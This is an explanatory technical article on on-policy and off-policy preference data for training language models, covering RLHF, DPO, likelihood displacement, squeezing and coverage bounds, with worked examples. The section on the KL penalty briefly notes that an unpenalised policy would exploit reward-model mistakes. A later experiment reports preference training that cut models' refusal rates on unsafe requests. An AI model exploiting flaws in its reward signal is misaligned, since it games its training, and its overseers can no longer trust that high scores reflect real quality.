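# On-policy and off-policy preference data: when fewer online comparisons outperform larger offline sets

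## What preference data are and what on-policy means

Preference data consist of records that each hold a prompt, two responses to it and a judgment of which response is better. Developers use them to train language models that have already learned to predict text and follow instructions. The data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the responses itself. They are off-policy when the responses came from another source, such as another company's model, a human writer or an older checkpoint (a saved earlier state) of the same model. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that on-policy data produce better models, in some experiments with far fewer judgments. The apparent size of the effect depends a good deal on what counts as "on-policy" and as "data", and papers use both terms loosely.

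This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and its modern form to the projects behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2. The paper also explains that RLHF uses comparisons instead of scores because people struggle to rate a response accurately on an absolute scale and find it easier to pick the better of two.

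### From a choice to a trained model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

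Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens in order. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. The result is called the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning. In the pipeline that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, the SFT model produces two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. The preferred response is $y_w$, the other is $y_l$, and the judgment is called a label. Labels can also come from an AI judge or a simulator.

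To turn choices into something trainable, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model is a simplification because it can't represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues defend it only as a useful approximation.

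A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Its usual starting point is the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the reward model scores winners further above losers. Nothing in it constrains the scores of responses unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$.

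RLHF then adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying too far:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, explain that the penalty is used in practice because the reward model makes mistakes that an unpenalised policy would exploit.

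This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the reference distribution tilted towards high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, so the formula is hard to use directly. The trick in direct preference optimization (DPO) is to solve the equation for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

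$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to give it than the reference model is. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

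The RLHF objective averages over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, so estimating it requires responses from the current policy, while the DPO objective averages over $\mathcal{D}$, which can contain responses from any source. Dong and colleagues point out that both objectives lead to the same policy if the optimisation is perfect, but according to Tajwar and colleagues that would require full data coverage and infinite computation. Without these, the source of the responses can matter.

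### Three questions inside the word "online"

Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) calls InstructGPT-style RLHF "offline" because its preference dataset never grows. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF "online" because the policy trains on its own samples. Tajwar and colleagues classify on-policy samples scored by a learned reward model as offline model-based reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the two words "lack a unified definition" for language models, and calls RLHF online for simplicity.

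These accounts all describe the procedure correctly, but they address three separate questions: who wrote the responses that the labellers compared, whether the labellers compared them before or during training, and whether the policy updates on fresh samples of its own, regardless of who or what scores them. Four combinations of answers cover nearly everything in the literature.

| Setting | Who wrote the labelled pairs | When the labels arrive | What the policy trains on | Example |
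|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs from other models | Other models, or people | Before training | The fixed pairs | DPO on a public dataset |
| Fixed pairs from the starting checkpoint | The SFT model | Before training | The fixed pairs | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it |
| Fresh samples, fixed reward model | The SFT model or other models | Before training | New responses from the current policy, scored by the reward model | Standard RLHF |
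| Fresh samples, new labels | The current policy or a very recent version | During training | New responses from the current policy | DPO with an AI judge in the loop |

DPO on fixed pairs often uses responses that the reference model did not generate. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling the pairs from the reference model, but note that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

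That reduces only one of the two shifts described in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The initial shift is between the source of the dataset's responses and the starting checkpoint, and the gradual shift is between the starting checkpoint and the policy as it changes during training. Pairs sampled from the model's own starting checkpoint remove the initial shift but leave the gradual one. Strictly, they are on-policy for the first update and off-policy after that. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in its work on mathematical reasoning, where a response sampled in round $k$ is on-policy for an update in that round and off-policy if reused in a later one.

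Both gaps are measurable. To measure the initial gap, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback and compared the probabilities that several starting models assigned to their own responses and to the dataset's. The model's own response was likelier in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In the rest, the dataset's response was at least as likely, so the label "off-policy" covers responses at a wide range of distances from the policy. For the gradual gap, Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The ratio can get this large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Over 250 tokens, making each token about 10% likelier is enough.

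The third setting causes the most confusion because it is offline in one respect and on-policy in another. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a recent Google DeepMind paper, uses a baseline of this kind and calls it "offline RLHF". The baseline collects all its labels on responses from the SFT model and fits a reward model to them. Only the labels are offline, however, because each policy update samples a new pair of responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the finished reward model. A reader who takes "offline RLHF" to mean training on a fixed set of responses will misjudge the baseline against which the paper compares its online method.

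The third and fourth settings differ in whether responses receive new labels. In the method of Guo and colleagues, which belongs to the fourth, the current policy writes two responses, a separate language model picks the better one, and a DPO-style loss immediately updates the policy. The judge is as fixed as any reward model, but each of its verdicts is a new label, whereas a reward model can only extrapolate from existing labels. Dong and colleagues also define their iterative scheme in the fourth setting. Each round updates the policy on all data so far, samples prompts, draws two responses to each, and adds the labeller's preferences to the data. But they could not afford human labellers, so their experiments used a preference model trained on open datasets instead, which puts those experiments in the third setting by the definitions here.

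A pair can be half on-policy. In the online setting of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a different sampling policy. Guo and colleagues call a pair "on-policy" only if both responses come from the current policy.

### What "fewer samples" can mean

A dataset's size is normally its number of labelled pairs. Gao and colleagues list WebGPT with 20,000 comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF with 170,000, SHP (whose responses are all human-written) with 385,000, and a set of roughly a million labelled by a model. When the pairs are fixed, the responses already exist and the number of labels equals the number of pairs. Once the policy generates its own responses, the numbers of labels, pairs used to update the policy, distinct prompts, and generated responses can differ, and a method can use few of one but many of another.

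A reward model is the simplest way to get more scored pairs than labels, because once trained on a fixed number of labels it can score as many new pairs as the policy can generate. Asghari and colleagues' online method uses more computation to save labels, generating sixteen responses to a prompt and requesting a label for only one pair among them. Training on fresh samples can still require many labels. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps to change their model's behaviour visibly. At 128 pairs a step, that is about 256,000 AI-labelled pairs, more than all of HH-RLHF, and they considered it far too many for a single user to supply.

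Some studies also compare methods by how far training has moved the policy from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets computation aside and compares methods that start from the same labelled pairs at equal KL divergence. It calls this divergence a budget, though it isn't something a developer pays for. Labels are usually the main expense when people provide them, but with a cheap AI judge, generating the responses may well cost more.

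The weaker form of the claim is that, for the same number of labels, a policy trained on its own current responses ends up better than one trained on a fixed set. Tang and colleagues test a strict version of this, in which both arms use the same loss and start from the same labelled pairs. One arm trains the policy directly on those pairs. The other uses them to train a preference model, which then judges the policy's fresh responses. Because both arms use the same labels, any advantage for the second cannot come from having more of them. In a looser version, each arm gets the same number of labels but for different responses, so one arm's labels may be more informative than the other's.

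The strong form of the claim is that a small number of labels on the policy's own responses can match a fixed set many times larger. For example, Asghari and colleagues report matching 200,000 simulated labels with fewer than 20,000. Tang and colleagues compare the first and third rows of the table, while Asghari and colleagues compare the third and fourth.

Evidence for the weak form is not enough to establish the strong one, because the number of extra labels the offline method would need to match a given lead depends on how fast it is still improving. Researchers usually measure quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed opponent's. Matching a two-point lead may take hundreds of thousands of labels if doubling the fixed dataset barely changes the offline method's win rate, but very few if that win rate is still rising steeply.

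## Why comparing the model's own responses changes its behaviour more

One reason why a label on the model's own responses can do more lies in the arithmetic of a single DPO update. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a policy that has only a few possible responses to one prompt. Such a policy has one adjustable number $z_i$, a logit, for each response, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

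$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through $\log p_w - \log p_l$. The softmax denominator cancels, leaving the difference in logits, $z_w - z_l$. A gradient step therefore raises the winner's logit by a small amount $h$, lowers the loser's by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model, $h$ is the same for every pair.

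Equal pushes on the logits have very unequal effects on what the model writes. Let $r_i$ be the reward of response $i$, and $m = \sum_i p_i r_i$ the expected reward. Differentiating the softmax gives $\partial m/\partial z_i = p_i(r_i - m)$, so one update changes the expected reward by about

$$\Delta m \approx h\,\big[\,p_w(r_w - m) - p_l(r_l - m)\,\big].$$

Each response contributes to the policy's expected reward in proportion to its probability. In an invented example, responses A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the expected reward is 0.40. The table gives the effect of each correctly labelled pair and how often two independent samples from this policy would produce it.

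| Pair | Change in expected reward | Share of pairs sampled from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | +0.468h | 45.6% |
| C over A | +0.256h | 1.2% |
| B over D | +0.232h | 0.76% |
| C over D | +0.020h | 0.02% |
| C over B | −0.212h | 0.76% |

(The other samples contain the same response twice, or A with D, which have equal rewards.)

"B over A" improves the policy 23 times as much as "C over D", although the reward gap between C and D is twice as wide. The policy almost never writes C or D, so changing their order hardly affects its output. "C over A" does better, but 0.240 of its 0.256 gain comes from making A less likely, which matters because the policy writes A most of the time. "C over B" is a correct label, but it temporarily makes the policy worse because B loses probability and most of it goes to A.

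The same numbers also show a weakness of on-policy data. C is the best response, but it appears in only about 2% of sampled pairs. A policy that learns only from its own samples will quickly learn to prefer B to A, but it may take a long time to discover C. A dataset written by a stronger model could include C in every pair.

How much DPO changes a response's probability also depends on how often the response appears in the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that one DPO gradient step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its frequency in the training pairs, multiplied by the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance that the current policy implies. The step therefore doesn't change the log-probability of a response that never appears in the pairs.

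How fast a response's logit moves depends on how often the response appears in the data, and how much that movement affects the output depends on the response's probability under the policy. On-policy sampling makes the frequency match the probability, so the logits that are pushed most are those that affect the output most. In the four-response example, if the labels are correct, a pair sampled from the policy raises the expected reward by 0.217h on average, compared with 0.096h for a pair drawn evenly from the four responses. The on-policy gain is larger even though half of the on-policy pairs compare a response with itself.

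### Shared parameters and falling winners

The example leaves out something important. A real network has no separate logit for each response. Its responses share parameters, so an update on one response also moves others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the predictions for one input $x_o$, after a step of size $\eta$ on another input $x_u$ with target $y_u$, as a product of three terms:

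$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u).$$

$G$ is the push the loss applies to the training example's logits. $K$ measures how much the two inputs rely on the same parameters, and $A$ converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability. For example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on a 4 makes it more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

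Language models behave similarly. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the winner became more likely, the loser became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely, so an update on "C over D" might be worth more than 0.020h if B resembles C. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, however, many of the winners became less likely.

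In the four-response policy, a pair's own winner can't lose probability, since $\log p_w$ always rises by $h(1 - p_w + p_l)$, but in real networks such losses are common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the winners' average log-probability falls along with the training loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on test data.

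The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Suppose both start at 0.10, and training takes the winner to 0.05 and the loser to 0.01. Their ratio rises from 1 to 5 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the winner is now half as likely. The other 0.14 of probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss is the same whether those responses are good or bad.

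In principle, the KL penalty should keep the probabilities of unseen responses close to the reference model's. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show why a fixed dataset can't guarantee this. They derive the same DPO loss from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At the optimum of that objective, every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, has at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model. The result requires only that some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset, which is very likely when the dataset has two responses to a prompt.

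They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on a public dataset of ready-made summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less probable in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained model's win rate against its starting checkpoint was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Ordinary overfitting could explain part of that decline, but most of it was avoidable, because a modified loss that resists displacement held the win rate between 50.6% and 51.0%. Even with that loss, the model was not noticeably better than the checkpoint.

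Whether displacement does harm depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues examined this for a single prompt with one-token responses. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal representation of the prompt. A DPO step moves the representation in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the winner's vector minus the loser's, so the tokens whose vectors point that way gain most. If the winner and loser have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour a token with a quite different meaning.

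Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" caused an even larger fall in the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants of "yes" with different spacing or capitals replaced it.

For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations and trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the two responses in each pair were, the more the probability of the preferred response fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. This fits the results of Tajwar and colleagues, who saw this probability fall on one dataset and rise on another whose pairs came from models of different ability.

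### Why the loser's probability matters

Two samples from one model are often alike, which can be a problem for on-policy pairs. Off-policy pairs have a different weakness, which Ren and Sutherland trace to the softmax. Training that pushes down the log-probability of one response lowers its logit, but also raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that other response's current probability. The logits of likely responses therefore rise a lot, and those of unlikely ones hardly at all. The figures below show the changes in log-probability, per unit of step size, when training only pushes down one response in the four-response policy.

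| Response | Reward | Probability | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | −0.305 | +0.105 |
| B | 1 | 0.38 | +0.475 | −0.115 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | +0.105 | −0.485 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | +0.105 | −1.485 |

A is a bad response that the policy gives often, and lowering its probability makes every other response more likely, including C. D is just as bad but already rare. Lowering its probability also makes B and C less likely, so only A gains, even though A has no reward. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because probability moves to whichever response was already the most likely. They prove it for logistic regression and find that it gets worse as the rejected response becomes less probable.

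In a DPO update on this small policy, the upward push on the winner exactly cancels these side effects, so they did not appear in the earlier calculation. The cancellation depends on both pushes acting in the same context. Two long responses usually diverge after a few tokens, and from then on the model predicts each next token from different preceding text, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly.

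An off-policy loser is more likely to be in D's position, and an on-policy loser in A's, because the policy had to sample it. Training on fixed pairs also turns losers of the second kind into losers of the first. As *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains, DPO keeps lowering the loser's probability, which strengthens the squeezing effect later in training. (Some papers, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. It is clearer to regard squeezing as one cause of displacement.)

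Several methods weaken the downward push on the loser or keep the winner's probability from falling. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge to soften the push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on image-captioning models, gives less weight to losers the model already rejects easily. This kept the probability of the top token at around 50–60%, and the captions scored better than those from standard DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a loss with an added term that trains directly on the winner. The winners' implicit reward, which measures how far their probability has moved from the reference model's, stayed within 0.072 of zero, while the losers' fell to −14.2. The added term stopped the winners from falling, but nearly all the separation still came from pushing the losers down.

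Fresh sampling deals with the problem differently. If displaced probability collects on an unlabelled response, the policy starts to produce that response, so it appears in the new pairs. At a probability of 30%, it would be in about half of them. If it is bad, it loses its comparisons, and by then it is a likely response like A, so lowering its probability makes the alternatives more likely. A fixed dataset provides no such correction, however far the policy drifts. This may also partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling winners from losers but worse at writing responses.

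The correction depends on sampling repeatedly during training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably, using pairs of responses sampled from each model only once, before training. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a reward model ranked the pairs whose responses had the same label. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

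Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead, so a small, well-chosen subset did better than the full set even though the responses came from the same source. A separate dataset of human-labelled responses from many other models also avoided the fall in refusal rates. In this experiment, clear contrasts between responses mattered more than whether the responses were on-policy. Because the experiment used fixed pairs, it can't show whether fresh samples would have reversed the fall. The mechanism suggests they would have helped, because once a model begins to comply, new pairs will more often contain both a refusal and a compliant answer.

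### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Lowering the probability of rejected responses can do harm, but training without it tends to be slower. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this part of DPO from the part that raises the probability of preferred responses, and finds that raising preferred responses does most to move the model towards responses like those in the data. Lowering rejected responses shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar responses later in training, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

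Tajwar and colleagues explain the speed of both on-policy sampling and downward pushes through the direction of a KL divergence. Let $q$ be the best policy under the RLHF objective and $p$ the current one. The forward and reverse divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The forward divergence is large when $p$ gives little probability to a response that is likely under $q$. Minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses, so it is mode-covering (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The reverse divergence is large when $p$ puts probability where $q$ has little. A policy can keep it fairly low by concentrating on only some of the good responses, so the reverse divergence is mode-seeking.

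Supervised training on a fixed set of good responses minimises a forward divergence, because the average runs over responses from the dataset. RLHF minimises the reverse one. Substituting the exact solution $\pi^*$ into the RLHF objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. Here the average runs over the policy's own responses, so on-policy training is mode-seeking.

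For a policy with one logit per response, a gradient step on the forward divergence changes each logit in proportion to $q_i - p_i$. A step on the reverse divergence changes it in proportion to $p_i\big[\log(q_i/p_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$. When the policy still equals the reference model, the second expression simplifies to $p_i(r_i - m)/\beta$, which is the factor from the DPO example divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the logits of the four responses change in proportion to the following values.

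| Response | Forward (mode-covering) | Reverse (mode-seeking) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.449 | −0.480 |
| B | +0.328 | +0.456 |
| C | +0.128 | +0.032 |
| D | −0.007 | −0.008 |

The reverse step moves more probability from A to B and raises the expected reward by 19% more than the forward step does. This advantage depends on $\beta$ and the learning rate, and it disappears at $\beta = 1$ with the same step size. The theorem of Tajwar and colleagues therefore has conditions. If two responses are equally likely now and the best policy strongly favours one, the reverse divergence separates them faster. If the best policy gives both much more probability than they have now, the reverse divergence can favour the one that is already more likely. When the policy can represent $q$ exactly, minimising either divergence eventually leads to $q$, but practical training usually stops well before that.

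Pushing down losers has a similar effect even on fixed data. It doesn't minimise the reverse divergence, but Tajwar and colleagues show that the freed probability goes disproportionately to the responses that are already most likely. The same thing happens in squeezing, so this shift can speed up learning or do damage, depending on whether the most likely response is a good one. That response may have no label in fixed pairs, but in on-policy pairs it is the one the judge evaluates most often, so the policy can concentrate quickly and still correct itself if it concentrates on the wrong response. The drawback is that C's logit rises only a quarter as fast under the reverse divergence as under the forward one. Even that small rise is hard to estimate from samples, since about 98% of the sampled pairs don't contain C.

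## Coverage and the number of comparisons needed

In the four-response example, the best response, C, appears so rarely that a labeller would have to see many pairs before training could discover how good it is. Theorists measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient. For a target policy $\pi$ and a source $\mu$ that writes the responses in the data, it is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

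$$\kappa(\pi,\mu) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. A coefficient of 50 means that some response is 50 times as likely under the target as under the source. The coefficient is infinite if the target can produce a response that the source never produces.

The coefficient enters error bounds through a short calculation. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of response $y$. Then

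$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)^2] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)^2 \;\le\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2].$$

Suppose the target is the best policy for $\beta = 0.25$, which gives C 58.3% of the time. The SFT model gives C 1% of the time, so $\kappa$ is 58.3. A reward estimate that is exact for A, B and D but wrong by 1 for C has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the SFT model's responses. On the target's responses the error is 0.583, or 58.3 times as large.

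The next table follows C as the policy improves. Each row uses the best policy for a weaker KL penalty than the row above.

| Policy writing the responses | Probability of C | Expected draws until C appears | Coverage coefficient for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.010 | 100 | 58.3 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.043 | 23 | 13.5 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.138 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Best for β = 0.25 | 0.583 | 1.7 | 1 |

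If ten appearances of C are enough to move down one row, collecting ten in every row takes about 1,320 draws, while collecting all forty from the SFT model takes 4,000. The first ten take 1,000 draws either way, so on-policy sampling only reduces the number of draws needed for the other thirty. A fixed dataset drawn evenly from the four responses would do better at first, because its coefficient for the final policy is only 2.3.

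*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example for rejection sampling, which generates candidate responses and keeps a selection that follows the target distribution. If the best response has a reward 1 higher than a typical one and $\beta = 0.1$, rejection sampling keeps only about one candidate in 22,000. With eleven intermediate targets, each a little closer to the final one, it keeps about 40% at each step.

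### What DPO needs and online RL does not

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to distinguish two ways of learning from the same fixed labels. The first is offline contrastive training, which includes DPO and its variant identity preference optimization (IPO). The second is standard RLHF with a fixed reward model, which the paper calls online RL.

Their analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and bounded true rewards. It also assumes that both methods estimate rewards well on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $J$ as the RLHF objective under the true reward, the bounds are

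$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(\kappa_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The global coefficient $\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}$ is the largest possible ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. One possible policy always gives the reference model's rarest response, so $\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}$ is one divided by the reference model's probability for that response. It is 100 in the four-response example. A model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary has about $10^{235}$ possible 50-token responses, and $\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}$ is at least that large. The local coefficient $\kappa_{\mathrm{KL}}$ considers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger than $\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}$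 and may be far smaller.

RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The trained policy maximises learned reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it does at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose divergence is zero. If all learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference model, so its KL divergence can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20.

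DPO has no such limit, so it can fail even when its error on the data is small. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model produces only the first two, and DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two by 0.01. The squared error on the data is then 0.0001. But with $\beta = 0.1$, each gets about 90.5% of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. RLHF would sample the third response, and the KL penalty would push its probability back down.

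The proof requires bounded learned rewards, because an infinite reward for the third response would make RLHF fail too. Song and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has no natural bound. The infinite penalty is less realistic, because a language model's softmax gives every response some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. Local coverage can also be poor, because even a modest KL divergence allows a very large probability ratio for a response the policy rarely gives.

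The argument suggests that DPO could gain from fresh samples even if nobody judges them. Hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, tests this idea. At each step it computes the DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs, samples responses from the current policy, and uses those unlabelled responses to estimate the KL penalty. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

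where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra penalty.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge and three runs per method. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27.1, compared with 42.2% and 44.9 for DPO. For a model with 2.8 billion, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49.0, compared with 44.4% and 69.0 for DPO. The smaller model's gain in win rate is less than two standard deviations, but the reduction in divergence is much larger than the noise for both models.

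The general chat experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF on summarisation, so the penalty can't account for the whole advantage of online RL. One possible reason given in the paper is that a separate reward model generalises better.

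### Pessimism and new batches of labels

DPO and IPO need global coverage, but some offline methods do not. Xiong and colleagues analyse pessimistic methods, which subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward. The policy then has little to gain from responses that the data barely cover.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with a weight vector of length at most $B$. A labelled pair carries information about the difference between its two responses' features. The matrix

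$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^\top$$

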